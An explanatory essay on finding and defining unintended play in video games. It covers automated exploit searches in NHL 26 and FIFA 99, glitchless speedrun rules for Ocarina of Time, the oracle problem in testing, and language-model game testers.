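A strategy's novelty can be measured by how unlikely an earlier program would have been to take the same actions. This measure needs no knowledge of hockey and would also have worked for goals scored without a shot. On a difficult StarCraft II map, Zhou and colleagues found six visibly different ways to win in six rounds, but they acknowledge that a program can satisfy such a measure with changes that nobody would notice. In hockey, an attacker could do this by wiggling the stick before taking the same shot as before.

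RAID is also easier to adjust. A tester who finds that it reports too many similar shots can change 2 metres to 3 and know what that means, whereas the effect of raising the threshold for D from 2 to 3 is much less obvious. Fuchs and colleagues wanted playtesters with no background in reinforcement learning to be able to adjust the search, so a crude rule about shots is probably better for their purpose.

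They also chose to train one program at a time for simplicity, even though the total time grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) describes a way to learn a whole set of policies in parallel, such as ten different ways for a simulated robot to move. Each policy has to earn at least a set fraction of the best reward, such as 0.9. Lowering this fraction, called the optimality ratio, allows more variety.

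That kind of setting suits a robot that should walk well in every style, but it is less suitable for finding exploits. If the best way to beat the goalkeeper scores 80 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.9 would rule out everything below 72 per cent. Players would certainly notice a trick that scored half the time. RAID's fixed limit of 10 per cent keeps such a trick, however strong the best one is. (A tester could lower the ratio, of course, but would have to know the best scoring rate to choose it sensibly.)

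*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes another approach, MADRID, which tests programs that play 11-a-side football. MADRID divides the pitch in advance into a grid of ball positions and looks for a situation in each cell where the tested program makes a bad strategic mistake. Mistakes in different cells don't compete with each other, so a single glaring weakness can't take over the search. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, the mistakes it found in TiZero, a leading football program, included poor finishing and a misunderstanding of the offside rule.

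A fixed grid gives a tester an overview of the whole playing area, as the Alberta maps of FIFA 99 did, but when two different mistakes fall in the same cell, it keeps only the worse one. RAID adds an entry only when it finds something, instead of filling fixed cells, so it spends no time on parts of the ice where nobody can score.

With programs based on language models, testers can get variety more simply, by asking for it. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, describe Buddy, an automated tester that Riot Games tried on an unpublished fantasy role-playing game. When they told it to win through heroic conquest, it fought the Goblin King at the end. When they told it to avoid unnecessary conflict, it finished the game through diplomacy. This is an easy way to cover styles of play that testers can name, but it would not have led them to ask for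 goals without a shot.

### Has the exploit gone?

After a developer changes the goalkeeper to remove an exploit, someone has to check that the change worked. Fuchs and colleagues warn against relying on running RAID again to see if the exploit is still on the list.

Two searches of the same version of the game found mostly similar strategies, but in a different order. Each search also found a strategy in its eighth round that the other never found. So an exploit can be missing from a second search's results even when the game hasn't changed.

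Suppose that a search finds a particular exploit 60 per cent of the time when it exists, and that the developer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the repair worked. If the exploit doesn't appear in a new search, the chance that it has really gone is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%.

If it doesn't appear in two independent searches, the figure rises to 86 per cent, and after three, to 94 per cent. Three searches of ten rounds each would take about 42 hours, which might be acceptable for one important exploit, but hardly after every small change to the goalkeeper. These figures are invented. A real studio couldn't do this calculation reliably because it wouldn't know how often its search misses a particular exploit.

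The old program can't show whether the trick still works either, because it learned to beat one exact version of the goalkeeper and even a slight change in his behaviour can make it fail. If he now starts moving a tenth of a second earlier, the program might miss every time, while a person who knew the trick would wait a little longer and score as before.

If the old program still scores, or a new search finds the same shot, the exploit is still there. If neither happens, the exploit may still be there, so a tester has to watch the original strategy, imitate it against the new goalkeeper and try some variations.

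Maniar and Banatt have an easier version of this problem. After Buddy completes a quest, another program turns the recording into a script that can replay the quest on later versions of the game without a language model. One script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Some early scripts failed because they relied on the recorded positions of characters who move, so the system now tests each script and repairs it until it works.

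This makes sense for a quest because the studio wants it to remain possible. If the script reaches the end, the quest still works, and if it doesn't, someone can investigate. For an exploit, the studio wants the script to fail, but it can fail for many reasons unrelated to the fix. A better test would be to try to adjust the script until it works again, which is closer to what a determined player would do.

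A studio could run a similar test by reversing RAID's rule and rewarding a program only for the suspicious type of shot, taken within 2 metres of the old position. The program could then spend all its time looking for a way around the repair instead of something new. If it failed after several attempts, that would be stronger evidence that the repair works than the shot's absence from the results of a general search, although a player might still find a variation from 3 metres away.

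### Starting with a list of approved shots

RAID doesn't distinguish exploits from skilful moves that the designers intended, so a person has to review every strategy after the search.

Testers can do some of this work before the search begins. Instead of starting with an empty list, they can give RAID descriptions of strategies the designers have already approved. The first program then gets no reward for those shots and has to look for others. At the rate of the early rounds, listing ten approved strategies could save about 14 hours of rediscovering them. Testers can also list exploits they know about but haven't fixed.

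The list also makes part of the designers' intentions explicit. They only have to decide whether they are happy with each strategy, which spares them the very difficult task of defining good hockey in general. RAID can then use their decisions in the next search.

But a strategy missing from the list may be a good move that nobody has reviewed yet, so a person still has to judge everything new. Data from real hockey may help a little. According to Electronic Arts' *NHL 26 to include NHL EDGE advanced stats data* (2025), the finished game uses official tracking data on the puck and players from all 32 NHL teams' arenas. A studio with such data could check how often real players score from a similar position. If a shot worked far more often in the game, the studio would have good reason to examine it more closely, but not enough to call it an exploit, since the designers might want more goals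 than a real match has.

Approval can also hide an exploit, because designers who approve a shot unintentionally approve every way of setting it up. For example, if they approve a wrist shot from (6, 3), RAID withholds the reward for every wrist shot within 2 metres of that point, including one that works only because the attacker first tricked the goalkeeper into leaving the net.

An approved shot can also become an exploit later. Suppose it scored 15 per cent of the time when the designers reviewed it, and a later change to the goalkeeper's reactions raises this to 90 per cent. RAID would never report this, because nothing would lead a program to take the shot. A studio that uses such a list would therefore have to retest the approved shots after each change, which is much less work than searching for new ones.

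## Ocarina of Time: players try to define a run without glitches

Once Electronic Arts had found a way of beating its goalkeeper, it could ask a hockey expert whether the method was fair. Speedrunners compete by comparing recorded times, so they have to know in advance which tricks they may use. Some have therefore tried to write down what counts as unintended play.

*We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports that speedrun.com, the most popular speedrunning website, hosts more than 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users. Most games have several categories, and players work out the goals and restrictions among themselves. An "any%" runner only has to reach the end of the game, while a "100%" runner usually has to complete most of the optional goals too. A "glitchless" category forbids glitches.

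The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, a Nintendo adventure game from 1998, shows why players might want such a category. The player guides the hero, Link, through a series of dungeons, first as a child and later as an adult. But a glitch called a wrong warp can send Link somewhere he isn't supposed to be able to go, which skips most of the game. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, reports that this glitch cut the any% record from 46 minutes to 21.

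### Four ways to travel

Some of the quickest ways to get around Hyrule are much harder to classify than a wrong warp.

As an adult, Link moves faster backwards than forwards, so runners cross long, open stretches in reverse.

An exploding bomb pushes Link away if he is too close. A runner can make Link jump off a ledge while holding a bomb timed to explode mid-jump, so that the blast carries him farther. Players call this a damage boost.

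When Link dies, he comes back to life at one of several fixed places. If that place is closer to the next objective, a deathwarp, which means killing him on purpose to get there, can be quicker than walking.

Finally, Link can sometimes pass through a solid object, which players call clipping. The best-known example is at the Door of Time, where a well-timed sideways hop pushes Link slightly into the wall. From there he can jump through the closed door and skip the first three dungeons.

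Only the clip clearly involves a programming error. The programmers presumably meant explosions to push Link and death to send him back, but they almost certainly did not intend players to save time by making him travel backwards and kill himself.

### A vote and two lists

The website ZeldaSpeedRuns, in *all dungeons and glitchless added to ocarina of time leaderboards*, called it "incredibly difficult" to write solid rules for a glitchless run and adopted a set that Japanese players had already used for some time. According to the rules, listed on the site's *Ocarina of Time* page, there is a "gray area" in defining a glitch, so a group of players voted on one list of techniques to allow and another to ban. Anything questionable that was on neither list was "probably banned".

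Then a player called Rosewater discovered the Gate Skip. As Kotaku describes it, a bomb launches the young Link off a high platform, and a slash of his sword carries him over a gate he isn't supposed to pass as a child. This saves four to five minutes. Players first thought it was possible only in a tool-assisted run, where software plays back button presses that a person has worked out in advance. But Daniel Baamonde, who held the glitchless record at the time, managed it by hand.

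The Gate Skip uses no unintended mechanics, but some runners thought its effect was as drastic as a glitch's. Makai, who was in second place, explained that Japanese players judged a trick by both its technique and its result, while Western players judged only the technique. Players also disagreed about whether "out of bounds" meant anywhere Link was never meant to be or only places beyond the normal edges of the map.

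The players ended up with two categories. *Submission #8036* (SwordlessLink, 2023) quotes the principle behind Glitchless Any%: "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." *Submission #8267* (SwordlessLink, 2023) explains that the rules of the other category, Glitchless All Main Quests, are meant to produce a run that *feels* glitchless. They ban more techniques and require the runner to complete all the main dungeons.

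| Technique | Glitchless Any% | Glitchless All Main Quests |
|---|---|---|
| Walking backwards | on neither list, but runners use it | on neither list, but runners use it |
| Damage boost | yes | yes |
| Damage boost while putting on hover boots | yes | no |
| Dying in order to travel | yes | yes |
| Dying for any other advantage | no | no |
| Clipping | no | no |
| Passing through a surface that is solid only from the front | yes | yes |
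| Going outside the map | yes | no |

In early 2023 the best human times were 2 hours 12 minutes for the first category and 3 hours 36 minutes for the second.

Judging only the means can have strange results. In Glitchless Any%, Link can enter the last tower by touching a part of its loading zone (the invisible area that makes the game load the next place) that sticks out within his reach. This looks very much like a glitch, but the rules allow it because he performs no glitch to get there. The rules forbid killing the boss Bongo Bongo by dropping a bomb on him from the room above, even though this sounds like a reasonable tactic. The bomb works only because the boss is so far away that the game hasn't started updating him. Until it does, the area where he can take damage is in the wrong place, where the bomb can hit it.

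A spectator couldn't tell which of these is legal without knowing how the game works internally. Even runners sometimes need help, and under the rules, anyone unsure whether something is a clip should contact a moderator.

### Implicit and explicit rules

In *A Practiced Practice* (2014), Scully-Blaker distinguishes a game's implicit rules from its explicit rules. Implicit rules are what a player assumes about the game's world, such as that Link can't walk through doors. Explicit rules are what the program does. For the Door of Time, the explicit rule is that Link can pass through it only if he hops into the wall in exactly the right way. Scully-Blaker concludes that speedrunners break only implicit rules, because nobody can break explicit ones.

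He also divides speedruns into two types. In a finesse run, the runner plays like an extreme version of the designer's ideal player and uses no game-breaking glitches. His example is a 4-minute, 58-second run of Super Mario Bros. In a deconstructive run, the runner uses glitches to skip large parts of the game. He cites a run of Super Mario 64 that took 6 minutes and 41 seconds and collected no stars, although players are supposed to collect at least 70 before the final boss.

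Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (2021), argues that runners can't use these distinctions to decide what to allow. It isn't clear who the average player is or what that player would assume in a land full of magic. Ocarina of Time has a dungeon with solid-looking walls that Link has to walk through. The explicit rules don't help either, because they include cheat codes, which programmers deliberately put into many games but speedrunners ban.

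Ricksand's best objection is that many techniques fit neither type of run. An ideal player wouldn't die on purpose, so a run with a deathwarp isn't a finesse run. But death works as the designers intended, so the deathwarp isn't a glitch and doesn't make the run deconstructive. The same is true of walking backwards and the damage boost. Most arguments about glitchless runs concern these techniques.

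This is a little unfair to Scully-Blaker, who was describing how runners treat a game's story and space, not writing a rulebook. His definition of speedrunning also already excludes cheats. But a rulebook would need a third category.

### The mechanic and the result

Ricksand takes a distinction between glitches and exploits from a YouTuber called EZScape, who defines a glitch as an unintended mechanic with an unintended result and an exploit as an intended mechanic with an unintended result. By these definitions, clipping is a glitch, while the damage boost and the deathwarp are exploits.

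This meaning of "exploit" is narrower than the one that fits the earlier cases, from FIFA 99 to NHL 26. In those cases, an exploit is any advantage the designers wouldn't accept, whether or not it involves a glitch. The grain strategy in Rise of Atlantis is an exploit in both senses, but the blinking pyramid in Q*bert is one only in the wider sense, because EZScape would call it a glitch.

EZScape's definition usefully separates whether a mechanic is intended from whether its result is intended, two questions that players had been arguing about together. It doesn't cover an unintended mechanic with an intended result. The bomb dropped on Bongo Bongo is close to such a case, since the boss is supposed to die and only the way he takes the damage is unintended. A rule that considers only the mechanic can still ban it.

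The wider definition depends on what the designers would accept, which varies. *The Speedrunning museum of accidents* (Scully-Blaker, 2018) compares two studios. In Nintendo's The Wind Waker, runners could make Link build up enormous speed in the water and cross the sea without his boat. Nintendo removed this from the 2013 remake and never explained why. The makers of A Hat in Time, by contrast, promised to leave a bug in the game after release if speedrunners valued it and it was unlikely to spoil the game for anyone else. They were mainly worried about bugs that ordinary players might trigger by accident.

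### Three theories of rules

Ricksand draws on three theories from the philosophy of sport to decide which techniques a glitchless run should allow. Formalists hold that the formal rules define the game completely. Conventionalists add the agreements players make about how to apply those rules. Interpretivists look for the best account of what the game is for and what skills it should test.

This is roughly how the theories treat the test cases, with a cheat code for comparison:

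| May a runner use it? | Formalism | Conventionalism (2023 rules) | Interpretivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking backwards | yes | yes | probably |
| Damage boost | yes | yes | no |
| Deathwarp | yes | yes | no |
| Clipping | yes | no | no |
| Cheat code | yes | no | no |

**Formalism** fails because it treats the program as the rulebook, so whatever a player can make it do is legal and a glitchless category has nothing to ban. Hemmingsen thinks it is a mistake to see the code as rules at all, and compares it to physics. Dick Fosbury used the laws of nature in a new way when he started going over the high-jump bar backwards, but whether athletes may do that is a separate question. This describes speedrunning better, but players still have to write every rule themselves.

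Hemmingsen also argues that ordinary speedruns ban cheat codes because the programmers intended them. A cheat code and a glitch can both make Link invincible, so the difference can't be how much skill they require. He argues that speedrunners enjoy defeating the programmers' intentions, which using a cheat code doesn't do.

**Conventionalism** gives the right answers for the 2023 rules only because it copies them, so players can't use it to judge whether they voted well. The older rules banned going outside the map and allowed Link to open underwater chests in his iron boots. The 2023 rules for Glitchless Any% reversed both decisions. Ricksand objects that the same run could be a record one year and invalid the next. I expect most sports have the same problem, since their rules change too, but the people who run a sport can usually give a reason for the change.

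**Interpretivism** could supply such reasons. The Rise of Atlantis team did something close to this when they removed the grain strategy and kept over-hiring. But the best account of most games is that players shouldn't rush through them, which would rule out speedrunning. Ricksand tries to avoid this by applying the theory to each mechanic separately. A runner may hurry, but must use running, bombs and death for their normal purposes. But death and explosions are there as punishments, so the damage boost and the deathwarp would both be illegal. Walking backwards would probably be legal because it is a way of walking.

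Ricksand also considers whether a deathwarp is like a strategic foul, in which a basketball player breaks a rule openly and accepts the penalty because it helps the team. A cheat tries to avoid being caught. In The Wind Waker, Link can run out of health and pick up a heart before the game registers his death, which is more like cheating, whereas a runner who uses a deathwarp wants the game to register his death.

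This separates the two neatly but is of limited use. Walking backwards carries no penalty, so it can't be a foul of this kind. Runners also can't simply allow whatever takes skill. Devil May Cry has an item that kills every enemy on the screen, and using it takes no skill, but it is a normal part of the game.

### What is true in Hyrule

Ricksand's own proposal, which comes from the philosophy of fiction, lets a runner use a mechanic as long as this doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world, even if the events make a strange story. Link may use a damage boost to cross a ravine, because blasts do push people in Hyrule. He may also visit the dungeons in the wrong order, since no law of nature there forbids it. He may not walk through an ordinary wall. The proposal also rules out invincibility cheat codes in most games, because nothing in the story makes the hero invincible.

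The deathwarp is harder to classify. In the story, Link may die and wake up somewhere else, or his death may never happen and the game is only giving the player another try. On the second reading, the deathwarp seems to be illegal, although both 2023 categories allow it. Walking backwards is also hard to classify, because Link's own speed is the only evidence that people in Hyrule move faster in reverse.

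If what Link does on screen is enough to show what is true in Hyrule, then a door he can jump through must be part of that world too. Ricksand considers a similar objection, that fans could explain glitches as magic. He replies that they should interpret a game as the game itself prescribes, without adding anything. Where the real designers' wishes are unknown or odd, he suggests imagining a hypothetical designer whose intentions a player can infer from the finished game. Such a designer would not have wanted Link to be able to jump through the Door of Time.

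That seems right about the door, but it relies on intention again. Ricksand says that a player could speak only of what the game prescribes, without mentioning designers. Even then, someone would have to decide which of the program's behaviours are prescriptions and which are mistakes.

He accepts that his principle would disqualify most current runs and that it doesn't work for abstract games. He claims only that it is clearer than the alternatives. That is fair for walls and cheat codes, but the principle would be much less useful for finding sweet spots. The corner kick in FIFA 99, for example, contradicts nothing in the world of football, where a player may aim a corner anywhere and a team-mate may shoot.

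### Why not just ban what is unintended?

In a November 2025 post titled *you can't just ban all "unintended game behavior"*, the speedrunner apriiori argues against the most obvious rule, using examples from the building game Minecraft.

In version 1.7, one achievement requires the player to visit every type of landscape in the ordinary world. By mistake, the game checks for those landscapes *and no others*. The player first has to earn another achievement in a different dimension, which has its own landscape, so the list can never match. If entering that dimension counts as setting off a glitch, then a glitchless runner can't finish the game at all. (apriiori calls this argument "incredibly silly", but it does follow from a literal reading of the rule.)

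Another bug sometimes makes an empty bucket look full of water. It slows a runner down by a second or two, but a strict ban on glitches would invalidate the whole run. A third bug makes the player eat two pieces of food instead of one. Most players hate it because it wastes food, but runners like it because the second piece takes no time to eat. It also happens by accident, so apriiori would allow it.

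In the last example, players deliberately allow a trick that is clearly unintended. To earn an achievement for a long minecart ride, runners climb onto the roof of the Nether, an underground dimension, and let carts push each other along without rails. They allow this because they don't want to build a kilometre of track.

A defender of the rule can answer much of this by narrowing it to ban unintended behaviour only when a runner uses it on purpose and gains an advantage. The bucket and the faulty achievement would then not break the rule. The minecarts would be an exception that the players have made for their own enjoyment, and a rule with exceptions can still be useful.

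The double meal is harder to judge, because a moderator watching a video can't tell whether the runner meant to do it. Someone also has to know what the developers intended. In some versions of Minecraft, a player can't be hurt for a moment after saving and reloading, and can use this to survive any fall. Each part of this may work as planned, but apriiori thinks it would be silly to let runners use it to get down from a tower. The narrower rule is a good starting point for debating a new trick, but players still need their lists to record what they decide.

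A list of banned techniques is harder to use with a search program. Cook and colleagues tried a simple search program on a practice version of the platform game Celeste, where spikes kill the character only if she is moving towards them. The program pressed buttons at random and soon rediscovered the spike jump, in which she passes through the spikes from below, touches the floor and jumps off again. Banning the spike jump to make the program find another way across is difficult, because the jump can be done with many different timings and with useless button presses mixed in. Cook and colleagues suggest changing the goal instead, for example by accepting only routes that are faster than the spike jump.

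## Why intended play is hard to specify

Like the speedrunners, the researchers had to decide in advance what counted as unintended, because a search program needs a criterion for what to report. None of the teams could write a full definition, so each used a stand-in that was easier to measure or agree on. Every stand-in leads to two kinds of mistake. Some examples below come from the cases, and the rest are hypothetical.

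| Case | Stand-in for "unintended" | Acceptable play it flags | Exploit it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA 99, Calgary | a goal scored | a realistic passing move | a trick for wasting time while ahead |
| FIFA 99, Alberta | a region where shots often go in | a shot past a goalkeeper who is out of position | a tiny spot that only a script can hit |
| Rise of Atlantis | a winning strategy | hiring too many troops early on | a loophole the computer players can't carry out |
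| StarCraft | a win with many survivors | good tactics against a weak opponent | a trick that always wins but costs most of the army |
| Wuji | a list of four bug types | an expert's very fast win | an easy win that takes a normal amount of time |
| NHL 26 | a scoring rate of at least 10 per cent | a well-taken ordinary shot | an unfair way to win the puck back |
| Ocarina of Time | a vote | dropping a bomb on a boss from the room above | entering the last tower through a badly placed loading zone |

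Most of these stand-ins measure how well a way of playing works. Exploits and skilful play both help the player, so success alone can't distinguish them. The speedrunners' vote differs because voters considered how each trick worked, but they could only judge tricks that someone had already found.

Missing an exploit is worse than flagging a fair goal. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, a set of games for evaluating AI testers, point out that people can quickly discard a false report, while a bug that testers miss may reach the players. Suppose a search finds 1,000 ways of scoring, of which 20 are exploits. A loose test that flags 18 of the exploits and a tenth of the other 980 leaves a reviewer with 116 goals to watch, which takes just under four hours at two minutes each. If a strict test flags five exploits and five fair goals, the review takes only 20 minutes, but 15 exploits stay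 in the game. The low threshold for NHL 26 therefore makes sense, as long as someone who knows what the designers wanted reviews the results.

### The oracle problem

Software researchers call the difficulty of finding a reliable test oracle the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They collected 694 publications on the subject and related areas up to 2012, and sorted them by where the oracle gets its information:

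- **A specification** (317 publications): a formal description of what the program should do.
- **Something else that already exists** (245): the documentation, for example, or an earlier version of the program.
- **General knowledge** (76): for example, that a crash is nearly always an error.
- **No automatic source** (56): a person has to judge, and the research tries to reduce the work.

Games rarely have a formal specification of fair play. Comparing a game with an earlier version can reveal that a shot has become much more effective, but not that it has always been too effective. General knowledge of how software fails is little help with an exploit either, because the game keeps running normally. A person therefore usually has to judge whether a strategy is intended.

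Barr and colleagues also give names to the two kinds of mistake. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and let G(a) mean that the behaviour really is acceptable. An oracle is sound if

D(a) ⇒ G(a),

so that everything it accepts is acceptable. It is complete if

G(a) ⇒ D(a),

so that it accepts everything acceptable. In the table of stand-ins, the third column lists failures of completeness and the fourth lists failures of soundness.

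They call G the "ground truth" and concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. For much ordinary software, though, a right answer exists even if the tester doesn't know it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 the correct answer is no, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A tester who has forgotten this rule can look it up.

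The designers decided to keep the over-hiring strategy in Rise of Atlantis only after watching it, so until then there was no decision to consult on whether it was intended play.

Barr and colleagues mention the possible solution of treating a person's judgement as correct by definition. This could work for a single designer who never changes their mind, but if two designers disagree, G(a) would have to be both true and false.

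A person often has to judge the results, so researchers try to make them easier to judge. Short tests help, and so do realistic ones, because people take longer to understand arbitrary inputs. The FIFA 99 team's preference for short button sequences also made results easier to judge. But favoring realistic tests can cause a search to miss exploits, which often depend on playing in a way that no tester would think of.

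Another option is to ask a crowd. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment with judges recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. The approach was feasible, but the judges needed enough documentation to tell correct results from incorrect ones. A crowd of players would likewise struggle to judge an exploit if the designers had never written down how they wanted the game to be played.

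### Decisions that nobody has made yet

Designers can't list every acceptable way to play, because players can combine a game's actions in too many ways. Listing every unacceptable way is no easier, since designers would have to think of each exploit first. *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds* (Kato, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) compares open-world games, in which players roam freely and choose their own goals, with self-driving cars. Both produce an enormous range of behaviour, but testers can count a car's violations of traffic rules, while games often have no equivalent rules.

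Testers can still use a list of known faults to decide where to look. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) presents 63 categories compiled from 189 sources, including research papers, videos and developers' accounts of finished projects. It includes game balance because errors in gameplay can spoil a game even when every function returns the right value. Testers can use this category as a reminder to check whether a weapon is too strong, but someone still has to decide how strong the weapon should be.

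The same event can also be right in one game and wrong in another, so a tester needs to know the game's world as well as its controls. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a boat flying through the sky, which may be a physics error in one game and normal in a fantasy game.

Whether play counts as intended can depend on how often a behaviour occurs. A defender in FIFA 99 may misjudge a rolling ball once, but he shouldn't do it in every attack. Kato and colleagues suggest that developers set limits on how often a behaviour may occur, taking into account how much harm it does. Suppose the designers will accept this mistake in one attack out of ten. If a defender made it at that rate, fewer than one in a thousand tests of 20 attacks would include eight or more mistakes. Eight mistakes in 20 attacks would therefore be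 strong evidence that he makes it too often.

This is a good test, but only after someone has noticed the mistake and chosen the limit. Until then, no one has a reason to make a program count how often a defender slows down near the goal line.

Designers may also form an intention only after seeing a strategy. Maglio describes an example from the shooter ULTRAKILL in *Examining Jank as Design Through Challenge Runs*. Players can parry an enemy's bullet, which sends it back as a much more powerful explosive shot. Early in development, they discovered that their own shotgun created a bullet so close to them that they could parry it too, which made the shotgun extremely powerful. The trick became so popular that the developer, Hakita, made it work more consistently instead of removing it.

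A tester who reported the trick as unintended would have been correct only until Hakita's decision. Kato and colleagues call this kind of oracle unstable, because expectations change with updates, balance adjustments and players' habits. A studio that saves its old test results therefore has to review the verdicts as well as the game.

Finally, people who know a game well can disagree about the same behaviour. Three professional testers checked the bugs in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, and a majority vote settled any dispute. This is a practical way to label every bug, but a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, even though it should leave a developer less confident. The vote also reflects the testers' opinions, which may differ from what the designers intended.

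### Blizzard and the rebuilt platform

In online competition, someone eventually has to rule on whether a win was legitimate. In February 2010, Ensidia, a European guild (organised team of players) in World of Warcraft, became the first to defeat the Lich King. The game's operator, Blizzard, suspended the players involved for 72 hours and took away their rewards.

Andrews (2012), in *WoW Archivist*, explains the bug. During parts of the fight, the outer edge of the platform falls away, and winged creatures called val'kyrs try to drop players over the side. When a player used a Saronite Bomb, an ordinary item that does a little damage, the missing edge came back. The val'kyrs then set their victims down safely on it.

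The ban notice in God is Geek's *Ensida Suspended For Glitching Lich King Kill* (2010) gave the offence as "Abuse of in-game mechanics or glitches with intent to exploit or cheat". Ensidia replied that its rogues regularly used bombs for extra damage and that the guild couldn't work out what was causing the bug. According to Blizzard Watch's *WoW Archivist* (2017), the guild's combat logs supported the claim that a rogue routinely used bombs. But Andrews reports that another member said the guild had identified the bombs as the cause and kept using them.

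The logs can't settle this. They show how often someone threw a bomb, but not what the guild knew at the time.

Whether Blizzard meant bombs to rebuild the platform is a separate question from whether the players meant to exploit the bug. Blizzard surely did not intend it, and most of the argument was about the players. An operator has to consider the players' intention before punishing anyone, but a tester can ignore it because the platform needs fixing either way.

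An automatic check could have found this fault without anyone foreseeing the bombs, by reporting whenever the edge was present during a phase when it should be missing. Such a check is much easier to write than a definition of a fair victory.

The ruling gave other guilds less guidance than a rule would have. Engadget's *Thoughts on the Ensidia ban* (2010) noted that the exact mechanics of the bug were unknown. One bomb may have been enough to trigger it, or players may have needed several in a particular place. The writer did not expect Blizzard to explain.

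Years later, the game's makers joked about the exploit. Mein-MMO's *Once the guild Ensidia was banned, now they are honored in WoW* reports that it was returning as an achievement in the expansion Battle for Azeroth.

Blizzard had earlier given the American guild Exodus the same 72-hour suspension for stopping a boss's helpers from taking part in the last phase of a fight. Andrews writes that the guild said in its defense that nobody could win the fight as designed. If that was true, the fight had no intended way to win, and Blizzard needed to fix the fight's design as well as the exploit.

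### Puzzles where every solution must use the idea

A puzzle designer can sometimes ensure that a puzzle has an intended solution and no unintended ones. Smith, Butler and Popović did this for Refraction, a game that teaches fractions, in *Quantifying over Play* (2013). The player places pieces on a grid to bend, split and combine laser beams until each target receives the right amount of power. The game is meant to make players practise particular ideas, so its designers can say what a solution should contain.

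Experienced designers still missed unintended solutions. In one level, they wanted players to add 1/12 and 1/12 to make 2/12. Some children add the tops and bottoms separately, and so think that 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12. To catch this error, a designer added two beams of 1/6. Much later, the team noticed that 2/12 equals 1/6, so a player could send one of the extra beams straight to the target without adding anything.

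To see what went wrong, simplify the game so that a player chooses some of the four beams and adds them together. There are three ways to reach the target:

| Beams chosen | Total | Uses addition? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 and 1/12 | 2/12 | Yes |
| the first 1/6 | 2/12 | No |
| the second 1/6 | 2/12 | No |

The level passes if the designers require only that *some* solution uses addition. It fails if *every* solution has to.

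Two equal fractions can never work as this kind of trap. Adding the tops and bottoms of a/b and a/b gives 2a/2b, which equals a/b, so each extra beam already matches the target. If the designer uses 1/4 and 1/8 instead, a child who adds the tops and bottoms still gets 2/12, so the trap remains. Measured in twenty-fourths, the four beams are now 2, 2, 6 and 3, and the target is 4. Of the 15 ways to choose one or more beams, only 2 + 2 makes 4, so the only solution requires addition.

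Smith and colleagues write the general condition as

∃ s, p ∀ t (Solves(s, p) ∧ [Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p)]).

Here p is the puzzle, s is a solution the designer has in mind, and t is any attempt. The first part means that the puzzle has a solution, and the second means that every attempt that solves it uses the required concept. A playtester who follows the intended route checks only the first part.

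The paper explains its method with two imaginary people. Elise designs puzzles and shows that each has a solution, while Fiona looks for shortcuts. If they worked separately, Elise might keep proposing small variations on a puzzle that all fail for the same reason. The program does both jobs together, so when it finds a shortcut, it identifies what allowed it and avoids other puzzles with the same weakness.

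On a 2011-era laptop, the program took about seven seconds to make a puzzle in which every solution needs both a piece that splits beams and one that combines them. It took about two and a half minutes to make a puzzle that players can solve only by joining every piece into a single network.

This approach is the best partial answer to the problem of intent, but it covers only the intent that a designer can state. A puzzle that forces players to add fractions can still be dull, and Smith and colleagues don't claim to have captured everything that makes a puzzle good.

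### Why football is harder

The method does not carry over well to a football game, partly because designers don't expect every goal to use the same idea. They want players to score with headers, long shots, passing moves and lucky rebounds. They might say that an attacker should outplay the goalkeeper, but a program would need a way to measure that.

The condition also considers each solution separately, whereas the problem with the FIFA 99 corner kick is that the same solution always works. A designer could try a different rule:

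for every action sequence a, P(goal | a) ≤ 0.5.

Under this rule, no fixed series of inputs may score more than half the time. This would catch the corner kick. But if the test started with the ball in front of an empty net, it would also flag a simple tap-in, which should nearly always score. The designer could exclude empty nets, but that could miss exploits that work by luring the goalkeeper out. The rule would therefore need to distinguish fair ways of emptying the net from unfair ones.

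Proving that a rule holds is another difficulty. A Refraction puzzle has a limited number of arrangements and no random events, so a solver can use logic to rule out many attempts at once. FIFA 99 has far too many action sequences for a program to try them all, and each can have different results. A search can show that the rule fails by finding one sequence that scores too often, but if it finds none, such a sequence may still exist.

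Parts of other games are more like puzzles. Smith and colleagues suggest treating a level in a platform game as a puzzle that a player solves by reaching the last platform. In the Electronic Arts test map with climbable walls, the designers could have written the rule "every route to this platform uses the elevator". The program could then have automatically reported even a single climb as a violation.

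Such rules have the form "nobody gets B without A". The designers have to think of A and B, but they don't have to imagine the trick that would let a player get B without A. The method is therefore useful for keys, doors and required lessons, but not for deciding whether an attack is too effective.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a quest's instructions, predict what should happen next and compare the prediction with what happens. It doesn't need a formal rule for everything it checks, so it may detect a problem that nobody has written a test for.

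TITAN, the tester for online role-playing games, uses three kinds of oracle, which *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* describes:

- **Crashes:** the system records any crash and the actions that led to it.
- **Lack of progress:** after 20 actions without progress, the model reviews what it has done and considers whether a bug is to blame. If it stays stuck, it writes a report for a person to check.
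- **Time:** the system compares each action or task with its usual duration. It might report an action that normally takes one second but now takes ten.

TITAN found 82 per cent of the bugs in the main comparison. Wuji and a simpler language-model tester each found about 45 per cent, and professional human testers found about 18 per cent. For one of the two games, the paper gives conflicting figures for the other testers, though not for TITAN. TITAN's false alarm rate was 30 per cent. It used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

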